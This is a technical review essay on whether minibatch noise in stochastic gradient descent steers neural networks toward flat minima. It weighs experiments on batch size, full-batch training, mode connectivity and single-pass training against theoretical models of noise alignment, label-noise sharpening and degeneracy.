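A slide can also turn into exploration later. In the trough with noise along both weights, the slope drives $w_2$ until it is about half a unit from the minimum, which takes roughly 20,000 steps from a starting distance of 10. After that, a bulk-only step no longer lowers the loss on average, and $w_2$ wanders at random. The projection experiments began while there was still plenty of slope to descend, well before the stage at which Baity-Jesi and colleagues measured such diffusion.

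## Experiments that change the noise

Even if SGD mostly moves downhill, noise could still determine which valley it enters. To test this, experimenters have to compare runs that differ in their noise and in as little else as possible.

### Small batches and flat minima

Work by Keskar and colleagues in 2016 did much to popularize the claim about selection. They found that large-batch training ended at sharper minima than small-batch training, and that the large-batch networks did worse on new data, as Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues recount in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021). In 2017 Jastrzębski and colleagues linked the width of the minima that SGD reaches to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

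The basic correlation has held up. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, estimated the volume of the low-loss region around each trained network. When they varied the batch size, larger volumes were associated with better test accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that language models trained with smaller batches reached wider basins.

The accuracy lost with large batches is weak evidence that SGD searches randomly among minima, because batch size changes more than the noise. Large batches mean fewer steps per epoch, and Hoffer and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy largely by restoring the number of steps. Small batches also steadily push training toward flatter regions, which keeps sharpness further below the stability limit without any search.

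### Noise-free branches from a noisy run

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more direct case for exploration in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST with batches of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05. From many points along the run, they switched off the noise and continued with full-batch gradient descent. Without noise, each continuation should settle at the bottom of the valley where it started, so its endpoint identifies that valley.

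They measured the flatness of the endpoints as

$$F = \left(\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_{10}\right)^{-1/10}$$

where $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_{10}$ are the ten largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, one for each class of digit. This is one divided by their geometric mean. If five of the eigenvalues are 100 and the other five are 1, the geometric mean is 10 and $F$ is 0.1. Halving all ten doubles $F$, but halving only the largest raises it by just 7%, so $F$ can change very differently from sharpness.

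Branches that began later ended in flatter places and had a lower test loss than branches that began early. The same trend appeared in the average over 20 repeats of the run, and it weakened after what Yang and colleagues call the freezing time.

They located that point by comparing the mistakes that the endpoints made on test images. The similarity of two networks is the number of images that both misclassify, divided by the number that at least one of them misclassifies. If each gets 200 images wrong and they share 150 of those errors, the similarity is 150/250, or 0.6. Renumbering the hidden units would change the distance between the weights, but it does not change this similarity. The freezing time is the earliest moment after which all branches end in networks that make nearly the same mistakes.

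They then repeated the experiment with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, again with 20 runs per setting, all from the same initial weights. Stronger noise delayed freezing when time is measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. It also left the final weights of the 20 runs more spread out and, on average, in flatter places.

The effect on accuracy was weak. Yang and colleagues point out that the best of the 20 runs did better when the noise was stronger, but the best of 20 can improve simply because the results vary more, even if the average stays the same.

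The timing fits poorly with the flat-valley picture. In most settings, freezing came no later than the step at which the network first classified every training image correctly. If SGD explores different valleys, it does so during its descent and stops at about the time when, according to the 2014 account, exploration should begin.

It is also uncertain whether the weights hop between valleys. A later branch has had more noisy steps, and noise steadily pushes the weights towards lower sharpness even within a single valley. That drift would make later branches flatter and could gradually change their mistakes too, so comparing mistakes cannot show whether the weights jumped over a barrier or drifted without crossing one. Yang and colleagues found barriers on the straight lines between the endpoints of independent runs, but so did earlier researchers whose solutions turned out to be connected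 by curved paths.

The range of learning rates also complicates the result, because the stability limit of $2/\eta$ falls from 1,000 at the lowest rate to 20 at the highest. The runs with high learning rates might therefore have ended in flatter places even without noise. Comparing batch sizes at a single learning rate removes this problem, but not the drift. Yang and colleagues respond by using a model to argue that noise can favor flat valleys even when every valley is stable. They also report results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, but their main evidence comes from a small network on an easy task.

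### A surface with two valleys

The model has two weights. One, $y$, measures progress through training, and the other, $x$, runs across the surface:

$$L(x, y) = L_0(y) + \begin{cases} x\,(x - g_1)/f_1 & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ x\,(x + g_2)/f_2 & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

A single valley splits into two as $y$ increases. The values $g_1$ and $g_2$ set each valley's distance from the ridge at $x = 0$, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ set how flat each is. All four grow with $y$. The valleys always have the same depth below the ridge, but the right one is flatter by a constant factor $\gamma = f_1/f_2$.

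The crucial assumption is that the variance of the noise in each valley is proportional to the curvature there, so the weights shake more in the sharper valley and escape from it more often. The escape rate falls roughly exponentially with the height of the ridge relative to the strength of the noise. If this ratio is $b$ in the sharper valley and $\gamma b$ in the flatter one, the odds of finding the weights in the flatter valley grow in proportion to $e^{(\gamma - 1)b}$.

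This seems to predict the opposite of what Yang and colleagues measured, because stronger noise makes $b$ smaller. For example, if $\gamma = 2$ and $b = 2$, noise four times as strong at the same point in training cuts $b$ to 0.5 and divides the odds for the flatter valley by about 4.5.

But the weights keep hopping until the ridge becomes too high to cross, and stronger noise postpones that moment. Yang and colleagues estimate that hopping stops when

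$$b \approx \ln\frac{\sqrt{\Delta}}{c}$$

where $\Delta$ is the strength of the noise and $c$ is roughly constant. Quadrupling the noise raises $b$ at the moment of freezing by $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, which doubles the odds that the weights end in the flatter valley. The noise does its work by keeping the choice open until the difference between the valleys matters more. In simulations with 2,000 runs per setting, half starting on each side, stronger noise delayed freezing and made the flatter valley more likely, as in the MNIST network.

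The model shows that this mechanism is possible. It is weaker evidence that real networks work this way, because Yang and colleagues designed the surface's valleys to flatten and its ridge to rise as training proceeds. The estimate also fails when the noise is so strong that hopping never stops.

### Copies of one network with different noise

Larger image classifiers also settle into a region early in training. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies and trained both to the end, using different random orders and random alterations of the images for each copy. They then measured the error rate along the straight line between the two final networks. They called the network stable if the highest error on the line was less than 2 percentage points above the average error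 at its ends.

| Network | Stable if copied from | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST network | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

When the copies separated at the start, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except the small one. After the points in the table, which are for test images, different noise no longer led to solutions with a barrier between them. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point Frankle and colleagues tried.

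Copies made later have less time to move apart, which might by itself explain the result. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 for a complete new run, with the learning rate reset to its initial high value. The results were indistinguishable from before. The extra training did not move the copies into regions separated by a barrier, which is strong evidence against the idea that SGD keeps finding new valleys late in training.

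VGG-16's final region is also determined while the straight line to its final weights still has a barrier. Copies trained with different noise from step 1,000 or later end in the same region, but in Frankle's later slices, the line from a point in the run to the final weights had a barrier until about step 8,000.

None of this shows that early noise steers training toward flat regions. If two copies start near a point where training could go either way, any small difference may send them to different regions. Frankle and colleagues measured whether the copies separated, not whether the noise took them somewhere flatter. In their experiments on pruned networks, which keep only a small fraction of the weights, the networks more sensitive to noise tended to be less accurate. Noise could still move the weights to a flatter part of a region once training has settled into it.

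### Full-batch training that matches SGD

If noise selects better minima, removing it should reduce accuracy. Geiping and colleagues first tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs. Accuracy on held-out images fell from 95.70% with SGD to 75.42% with full-batch gradient descent. But SGD took 117,000 steps in those 300 epochs, while full-batch gradient descent took only 300.

They closed the gap in stages:

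| Training | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer run | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also with clipped gradients | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also with a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Same, with the penalty on smaller blocks of images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a fixed limit, which helps training survive the loss spikes at the edge of stability. The penalty is the more revealing ingredient. Geiping and colleagues divided the training set into fixed blocks and added to the loss

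$$\frac{\eta}{4}\,\operatorname{average}_B\,\lVert g_B \rVert^2$$

where $g_B$ is the gradient on block $B$.

This penalty is used because steps of finite size do not quite follow gradient flow. Over a time $\eta$, gradient flow includes the second-order term $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 H\nabla L$, which a full-batch step leaves out. The step therefore acts like gradient flow on a slightly different loss, $L + \tfrac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, whose extra term cancels the second-order one. For SGD, the extra term contains the average squared length of the minibatch gradients, which equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the minibatch noise. SGD therefore tends to move towards weights at which the minibatch gradients are similar. The penalty has the same effect without random sampling. Adding it to SGD changed the accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, as expected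 if SGD already has most of its benefit.

All these runs still used random flips and crops of the images, so Geiping and colleagues also trained on a fixed dataset with ten altered versions of each image. Full-batch training reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%. Without any altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% at its usual learning rate and 90.07% at double that rate.

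Randomness alone helped little at best. Adding random noise to the full-batch gradient lowered the accuracy to 61.41%, and multiplying the gradient by random factors raised it only to 79.25%. SGD still reached 95.25% when it used the same minibatches in the same order every epoch. Most of the small drop in accuracy seems to have come from batch normalization.

A defender of the selection claim can fairly reply that the penalty has the same effect as the noise. Without it, the full-batch network stayed almost two percentage points behind SGD, and the higher learning rate helped only once the penalty was in place. But a defender who makes this reply gives up the claim that random exploration matters. If a deterministic term can replace the noise, then the noise matters because of the average direction in which it pushes the weights, not the different places it takes them. The demonstration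 is limited to CIFAR-10, although the same recipe worked for several architectures. ResNet-152 did slightly better with the full batch than with SGD, and VGG-16 slightly worse.

### Training that sees each example once

Image classifiers usually pass over the same data many times, but language models mostly see new text at every step. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, found that noise affects the two cases differently. They trained ResNet-18 on up to 5 million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, and the language model GPT-2 Small on web text. In one version of each experiment every example was new, and in the other the network trained repeatedly on a subset of 50,000 images or about 100 million tokens. They compared batch sizes after equal numbers of steps, which separates the effect of noise from the number of updates, although it means that runs with larger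 batches process more data.

The runs with small batches eventually reached a lower test loss when data was repeated, but larger batches did better throughout when the data was new. The same happened on ImageNet, where Vyas and colleagues approximated new data by training for only ten epochs on randomly altered images.

Larger batches might do better because they lead to a different valley, or because smaller batches, which are noisier, follow the same route less efficiently. To test which, Vyas and colleagues raised the batch size of a GPT-2 run from 64 to 512 after 60% of its steps. The loss dropped sharply and then, with a delay, followed almost exactly the curve of a run that had used batches of 512 from the start. The small-batch run seems to have been further back on the same route. Zhou and colleagues also saw loss curves come together when they increased the batch size.

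Two networks with equal losses can still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared the probabilities they assigned. After the batch size increased, the formerly noisy network differed from a low-noise network at the same loss about as much as two low-noise networks with different initial weights differed from each other. Noise therefore probably doesn't lead to a different kind of solution. The weights could still end in different valleys, since those of two low-noise runs with different initial weights probably do.

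On a quadratic loss, the gradient is a linear function of the weights, so SGD provably follows the noiseless path on average, and the noise only scatters it around that path, as in the noisy parabola. This result doesn't cover the self-stabilization mechanism or the two-valley model, because both depend on curvature that changes from place to place.

Defenders can restrict the selection claim to training with repeated data, where Vyas and colleagues agree that noise often helps. A flat minimum may keep a network from fitting its training examples too closely, a danger that largely disappears when every example is new. Small batches might also lead to flatter weights in single-pass training without improving the loss. These experiments can't rule that out, because they compared losses and predictions, not curvature. Still, limiting the claim to repeated data is a substantial restriction, because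 it leaves out the way most large language models are trained.

### Good solutions without gradient descent

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, trained networks without gradients. Their "guess-and-check" method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and repeats this until a network classifies all its training examples correctly. With two classes, a network that assigned labels at random would fit 16 examples about once in 65,000 attempts and 32 examples about once in 4 billion, so the experiments used between 2 and 32 training examples, taken from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The network was a small convolutional one with over 10,000 weights.

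Such a network can fit its training examples perfectly and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet networks found by guessing did about as well on test images as networks trained with SGD, when compared at similar losses after rescaling their weights. When losses weren't matched, the SGD networks did much better, because most successful guesses have a higher loss.

Chiang and colleagues explain this by volume. If one basin is twice as wide as another in each of 100 directions, its volume is about $10^{30}$ times as large, so almost any method that finds a low loss will end in the wide basin. Training could therefore reliably reach flat minima even if noise did not bias it toward them.

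Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, showed that the original comparison was unfair to SGD. It started with weights between −1 and 1, which make the network's outputs very large. Once such a network classifies all the training examples correctly, its loss and gradient are almost zero, so SGD practically stops. They trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of zeros and sevens. With the original initial weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With standard initial weights, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guessing stayed about the same.

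Making the network wider also improved SGD but hardly affected guessing, whereas making it deeper hurt both. So gradient training is itself biased toward good solutions, at least with very few examples. But the comparison does not show that this bias comes from noise, because guessing lacks both the noise and the gradient. Testing that would require a comparison with full-batch gradient descent from the same initial weights.

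The advantage of gradient training seems to shrink with more data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Guessing weights at random would take too long, so they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many settings of the weights give each combination of training and test accuracy. The method walks randomly through the settings, avoiding combinations it has already visited often, and estimates the counts from how strongly it must avoid each combination to visit them all equally. Across three architectures, the gap between gradient training and a typical perfectly fitting network generally narrowed as the training set grew. However, even 600 images is a small training set, and ordinary networks do not restrict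 their weights to two values.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect random solutions to do well. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width $W$ and depth $D$, drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit $n$ training examples closely. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can represent the true relationship, they prove that the large network's error rate on new data is, with high probability, at most of order

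$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The bound grows in proportion to the large network's width, although its number of weights grows with the square of the width. The proof works by showing that one can extend the small network into the large one in an enormous number of ways, so these good solutions take up far more volume than the bad ones. It involves no optimizer and therefore no noise.

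Fan and colleagues tested the volume explanation on trained networks. They measured how far they could move the weights in each of 500 random directions before the training loss exceeded a threshold, and estimated the size of the basin from these distances. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks found by ordinary training had larger basins than networks that fit the same data but had also been trained on mislabeled examples. This fits the volume explanation, but networks with larger basins were not always more accurate. Networks trained on all of MNIST also fit any small part of it, and they do much better on new images than networks trained on that part alone. Yet their basins are much smaller on the loss surface of the small part, and training on that part did not find them. A preference for large basins, whatever its source, can therefore lead training away from the solutions that do best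 on new data.

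## Mathematical models of what noise prefers, and whether flatness is well defined

The size of a basin and the curvature at its bottom both depend on the scale of the weights, which can change without changing the network's output. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction the same but can greatly raise the curvature. Dinh and colleagues used this point in 2017 to argue against the idea that flat minima do better on new data.

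The two-weight loss from the 2014 paper, $L = (1 - w_1 w_2)^2$, shows how large the effect can be. At any minimum, where $w_1 w_2 = 1$, the Hessian is

$$H = 2\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1 \\ 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 0 and $2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. The sharpness is therefore 4 at $(1, 1)$ and about 200 at $(10, 0.1)$. Both settings multiply the input by exactly 1, so no test on new data could tell them apart.

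This is a serious problem for any claim that sharpness determines accuracy, but much less of one for the claim that SGD prefers flat minima, because rescaling the weights affects SGD. With a learning rate of 0.05, the stability limit is 40, so gradient descent can settle at $(1, 1)$ but not at $(10, 0.1)$, even though both points give the same function.

### Measures that survive rescaling

One reply is to measure curvature relative to something that rescaling changes by the same factor. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, use

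$$S_R = \operatorname{tr}\left(G^{-1} H\right)$$

where $G$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the network's predicted probabilities change as the weights move. If rescaling makes the loss curve more steeply in some direction, it also makes the predictions more sensitive in that direction, and the ratio stays the same.

In the two-weight example, suppose the network's output is the center of a bell curve with variance 1. Then $G$ is exactly half of $H$ at every minimum. Neither matrix has an inverse, because one direction has no effect on the output, but along the other direction the ratio of $H$ to $G$ is 2 at both $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$.

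The ratio is also 2 at all the other minima, which is the main drawback of this approach. With squared error, $H$ is proportional to $G$ wherever a network fits its training data exactly. The measure then counts only the directions that affect the output on the training data, so it cannot rank exact fits by how sharply the loss curves.

The practical version has a different weakness, because nobody can invert the full matrix for a large network. Ahmed and colleagues instead keep only its diagonal and add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. They acknowledge that rescaling changes this estimate, though much less than it changes the ordinary curvature. In their SGD runs on MNIST, the estimate was roughly 500 times the trace of the Hessian at all three batch sizes, so it ranked the networks in the same order as the trace.

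They also argue that SGD prefers minima that are flat by this measure, but the derivation is weak. In their approximation, the probability of ending in a basin depends only on $H$, and they acknowledge that $G$ enters the formula because they multiply and divide by it.

### Why noise might favor flat minima

The best argument that noise favors flatness starts from where the noise comes from. With squared error, the gradient for one training example is the network's error on it multiplied by the gradient of the network's output. The output gradient tends to be long in directions of high curvature, so minibatch noise is strongest across the valley. It is also proportional to the error, so it fades as the loss approaches zero. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, start from the approximation that, near an exact fit, the covariance of the noise is about

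$$\frac{2L}{B}\,H$$

for a loss $L$ and batch size $B$.

In the noisy parabola described earlier, the noise had a fixed strength and simply held the weight at some height above the floor. Noise that grows with the loss can drive the weights out of a minimum altogether. Suppose several directions have the same curvature $\lambda$ and the rest have none. One step of SGD then changes the expected loss to

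$$\mathbb{E}[L_{t+1}] = \left[(1 - \eta\lambda)^2 + \frac{\eta^2 \lVert H \rVert_F^2}{B}\right] L_t$$

where $\lVert H \rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

Suppose a minimum has a curvature of 15 in each of four directions, and training uses a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 4. Full-batch gradient descent is stable up to a curvature of 20, and here each step without noise multiplies the loss by 0.25. The Frobenius norm of the Hessian is 30, so SGD noise adds $0.01 \times 900/4 = 2.25$ to that factor. The expected loss then grows 2.5-fold per step, and SGD leaves a minimum where full-batch gradient descent would have stayed.

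Wu and colleagues prove a general version. SGD can be stable at a minimum with zero loss only if

$$\lVert H \rVert_F \le \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{B}{\mu_0}}$$

where $\mu_0$ is a lower bound on how well the noise lines up with the curvature, and equals 1 if the approximation above is exact. In the example the limit is 20. Unlike the full-batch limit, this one applies to all the directions together, and it gets tighter as batches get smaller. At a minimum that breaks it, the expected loss grows exponentially.

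The alignment itself is well supported. Wu and colleagues found that noise was concentrated in the steep directions throughout training in four kinds of model. In a convolutional network, their alignment factor fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the network grew more than a hundredfold. Ahmed and colleagues found a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 between the diagonals of the noise covariance and the Fisher matrix in every configuration they compared on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

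This mechanism involves little exploration. SGD leaves a sharp minimum because its displacements grow, much as they do in full-batch training above the stability limit, without needing to visit and compare many valleys. The condition is only an upper limit, so it gives SGD no tendency toward the flattest of the minima that satisfy it. It applies to networks that can reach zero loss, which language models seldom do.

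### A model in which noise can favor sharpness

When the labels contain randomness that the network cannot fit, some minibatch noise remains even at the best possible weights. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly which solutions this noise steers SGD toward in a deep linear network. The network multiplies its input by $D$ weight matrices in turn and learns a linear rule from labels with random errors.

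They relied on an earlier result rather than solving the motion of SGD itself. With a small learning rate, SGD approximately minimizes the loss plus a penalty on the squared length of the minibatch gradients. Geiping and colleagues added the same penalty to full-batch training. Many settings of the weights reach the lowest loss, and for a very small learning rate the penalty selects those where the minibatch gradients fluctuate least.

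The solution with the least fluctuation is not always the one with the least sharpness, which Xu and colleagues measure by the trace of the Hessian. Near a good fit, the trace is the sum of each output's sensitivity to the weights. The fluctuation is the same sum, but with each sensitivity multiplied by the variance of the label noise on that output. If all the outputs are equally noisy, the two are proportional, so SGD selects the flattest solution. If some labels are much noisier than others, SGD can reduce the total fluctuation by making the outputs with less label noise more sensitive.

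A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs is small enough to check by hand. Its task is to copy two independent inputs of variance 1. Hidden unit $i$ receives input $i$ multiplied by $1/a_i$ and passes it to output $i$ multiplied by $a_i$, so the copy is perfect for any $a_1$ and $a_2$. If the label noise has variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$, then with one example per batch

$$\text{fluctuation} = 2\left(s_1^2 a_1^2 + s_2^2 a_2^2\right) + \left(s_1^2 + s_2^2\right)\left(\frac{1}{a_1^2} + \frac{1}{a_2^2}\right)$$

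$$\text{trace} = 2\left(a_1^2 + a_2^2\right) + 2\left(\frac{1}{a_1^2} + \frac{1}{a_2^2}\right)$$

When both variances are 1, these are the same expression, and $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ minimizes it. Otherwise the solution with the least fluctuation is sharper:

| Noise variances | $a_1^2$ | $a_2^2$ | Trace at least fluctuation | Lowest possible trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 and 100 | 7.1 | 0.71 | 18.7 | 8 |
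| 1 and 10,000 | 70.7 | 0.71 | 145.7 | 8 |

This happens because an error on the noisy output produces a gradient on every weight leading into it, including the unused weight from the first hidden unit. That gradient is proportional to the hidden unit's activity, so shrinking the activity reduces the gradient's fluctuation. A larger $a_1$ compensates for the smaller activity, and it adds little fluctuation because only the quiet output's errors pass back through it.

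For the full model, Xu and colleagues prove that SGD's preferred solutions all have the same trace, wherever training starts. If $\kappa$ is the largest noise variance divided by the smallest, the trace lies between constant multiples of $D\sqrt{\kappa}$ and $D\kappa$, so it grows without limit as the noise becomes more uneven. The solutions are the flattest available only when the noise is the same in every output direction.

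The experimental results are consistent with the direction of this effect. When Xu and colleagues made the label noise more uneven, training ended at sharper solutions in ordinary layered networks, recurrent networks and transformers, in both regression and classification. The increase in sharpness levelled off when the noise was extremely uneven, which they attribute to ending the runs too early. In a linear network, the sharpening stopped when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, which is good evidence that minibatch noise caused it.

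This kind of sharpening is separate from progressive sharpening, which also happens in full-batch training. Xu and colleagues suggest that the first kind may contribute to sharpening in language models, because words like "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs, and this makes the noise uneven.

Their theory assumes a small learning rate. It predicts where SGD would end up but not how long it would take to get there, and it cannot explain the edge of stability. They think a very large learning rate might suppress the bias toward sharpness. At any minimum where the network fits every label exactly, all the minibatch gradients are zero, so the penalty is the same at all such minima. The stability condition from Wu and colleagues applies in that case.

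### A trend in sharpness is not a preference

Xu and colleagues point out that initial sharpness determines whether sharpness rises or falls here too. In the copying network with noise variances of 1 and 100, SGD moves toward a trace of 18.7, so a run that starts below that value becomes sharper and one that starts above it becomes flatter.

In one experiment, a deep linear network was trained from initial weights of different sizes. The initial sharpness varied widely, but all the runs converged to the same sharpness. With the initial weights fixed, scaling the labels down lowers the final sharpness, so training can make the same network flatter on one version of a task and sharper on another.

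They propose splitting the final sharpness into the minimum needed to fit the data and the excess due to SGD, which are 8 and 10.7 in the copying network. Only the excess reflects a bias of SGD. Measuring it requires comparing the final solution with others that fit equally well, and the usual plots of sharpness against training time don't include that comparison.

### Cases built to make SGD fail

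Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, had already constructed losses on which SGD does the opposite of what people expect. Their simplest example has one weight and two equally common training examples. In one version, the losses are

$$\ell_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2, \qquad \ell_2 = -w^2$$

The average loss is $-\tfrac{1}{4}w^2$, which has a maximum at $w = 0$. With a learning rate of 0.8, full-batch gradient descent multiplies $w$ by 1.4 at every step and moves away from the maximum. SGD multiplies it by 0.2 or 2.6 with equal probability. A typical pair of steps multiplies it by $0.2 \times 2.6 = 0.52$, so $w$ shrinks towards the maximum in almost every run.

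The average of $w$ over all possible runs still grows by a factor of 1.4 per step, because a few runs happen to move extremely far away. A theory that tracks only the average would predict an escape that almost never happens. SGD does escape at learning rates below 0.5. When Ziyin and colleagues added a term $\tfrac{1}{4}w^4$, which creates a minimum on either side of the maximum, they found that no run converged to either minimum at a learning rate of 0.8, even though many had started close to a minimum.

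Another construction has two weights and four minima, two of them sharper than the others. The noise acts only along $w_1$ and grows with the size of $w_1$, so it vanishes at the sharper minima, where $w_1 = 0$, but pushes the weights out of the flatter ones, where $w_1$ is not zero. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, with suitable noise, SGD can converge only to the sharper minima. The average loss is also lower at those minima, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of sharpness. It does show that the noise at a minimum need not depend on the curvature there.

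They also trained a tiny network with one hidden unit, whose output for the single input 1 is $w_2 w_1^2$. The label was −1 half the time and 2 the other half, so the best prediction is 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.001, all runs reached that prediction. At 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at the saddle $(0, 0)$, where the loss is 2.5, above the minimum of 2.25.

Ziyin and colleagues call these constructions toy examples that are far from practice. The examples refute the claim that SGD prefers flat minima whatever the noise, but they don't show that real networks have noise of this kind. The alignment that Wu and colleagues measured suggests that the noise in many networks follows the curvature.

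### Slow movement in degenerate regions

In *singular learning theory*, which studies Bayesian learning, the relevant kind of flatness is degeneracy. A direction is degenerate if the curvature along it is zero. The loss $w^4$ is degenerate at its minimum and stays below $10^{-8}$ for weights up to 0.01 away, while $w^2$, which is not degenerate, does so only up to 0.0001. Some degenerate minima are flatter than others. A Bayesian learner gives each setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits the data. With enough data, if several minima fit equally well, nearly all the probability collects around the most degenerate ones, because they have the most low-loss volume around them.

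*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD. The blog post *my impression of singular learning theory* objects that no clear mechanism attracts SGD to the most degenerate points rather than to broad basins in general.

SGD may still spend a long time in such places because it moves slowly there. Under gradient flow from $w = 1$, the weight takes 2.3 units of time to reach 0.01 with the loss $w^2$, and about 1,250 with the loss $w^4$. Late in the second run, the weight is on very flat ground even though the flatness did not attract it.

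*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (Corlouer, 2024) found that noise often cannot speed this up. In the models it studied, the noise near a minimum is proportional to the Hessian, so it vanishes along the degenerate directions. The same alignment between noise and curvature that helps SGD leave sharp minima holds SGD in place here.

Whether SGD gets stuck on a line of minima depends on whether its noise can push the weights off that line. Suppose a network outputs $w_1 w_2 x$, and the correct output is zero but the labels are noisy. Every point on the line $w_1 = 0$ minimizes the average loss, but the noise pushes $w_1$ off the line unless $w_2$ is also zero. Once the weights are off the line, the average loss slopes down towards the origin, where both curvatures are zero. If the network outputs $w_1^2 w_2 x$ instead, the gradient of every example is zero on the line, so SGD stays at whichever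 point on the line it reaches.

Corlouer ran SGD on two surfaces that differ in this way. On the first, the runs zigzagged to the most degenerate point, as Bayesian theory would suggest. On the second, they stopped at various points along a less degenerate line, though no barrier separated those points from the most degenerate one. In one dimension, he saw SGD cross a barrier from a sharp minimum to a degenerate one. The sharpness of the starting minimum mattered more than the height of the barrier, which fits the idea that instability caused the escape. He saw no crossings between two degenerate minima.

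In some theories, noise does pull the weights towards degenerate regions. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) proves this for a variant of SGD that adds artificial noise to every update. Artificial noise does not vanish along the flat directions, so the result does not carry over to ordinary SGD. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material and conclude that SGD locally approaches a version of the Bayesian distribution, restricted to the places SGD can reach. The abstract of their 2026 conference version adds the condition that such a steady state exists. The restriction to reachable places matters for Corlouer's second surface, where the most degenerate point was practically out of reach.

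### The defense from statistical physics

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, are aware of most of these objections and still defend the flat-minima view. They point out that small-batch SGD usually settles at a lower sharpness than full-batch training at the same learning rate, and argue that this is evidence that noise favors flatness.

This comparison isolates the effect of the noise, but it supports only the claim that small-batch SGD ends up in a flatter region than it would have without noise. That can be true even if sharpness rises throughout the run and the weights stay in one valley.

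Huang and Deng also argue that aligned noise makes escape from sharp minima much easier than older theories assumed. They cite Mori and colleagues, who found that with squared error the difficulty of crossing a barrier depends on its height measured on a logarithmic scale, because the noise gets stronger as the loss rises. Climbing from a loss of 0.001 to 0.01 is then about as hard as climbing from 0.01 to 0.1. This makes the valley-hopping seen in models more plausible for real networks, but doesn't establish that it happens in them.

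They address the rescaling problem by replacing curvature with local entropy, which counts the low-loss solutions near a given point. Local entropy describes a wide region better than curvature at one point does, but rescaling also changes distances. In the two-weight example, the band of weights with a loss below 0.01 is about 0.14 wide at $(1, 1)$ and 0.02 wide at $(10, 0.1)$. A count of the solutions within a fixed distance would therefore differ by a factor of about seven between these two points, even though they represent the same function.

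Huang and Deng limit their defense. They cite Xu and colleagues for the reversal under uneven label noise, and say that the preference for flatter solutions under label noise depends on the model. They also describe SGD as a process that may never reach equilibrium, which weakens any argument that assigns each basin a fixed long-run probability.

### Does flatness predict performance on new data?

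Ahmed and colleagues' own experiments give mixed results. On MNIST, smaller batches led to flatter minima and slightly higher test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they varied the learning rate at a batch size of 128:

| Learning rate | Fisher-based sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,176,000 | 71.7% |
| 0.01 | 386,000 | 80.7% |
| 0.05 | 149,000 | 74.8% |
| 0.1 | 95,000 | 60.9% |

The flattest network was the least accurate. Ahmed and colleagues explain that training at the highest rate was unstable and never converged properly. This is a reasonable defense, since flatness could matter only among networks that fit their training data about equally well, but it means flatness alone is not enough to choose between training runs. They also offer a theoretical bound on the gap between training and test loss. As printed, the bound gets smaller as sharpness increases, which is the opposite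 of what they conclude from it.

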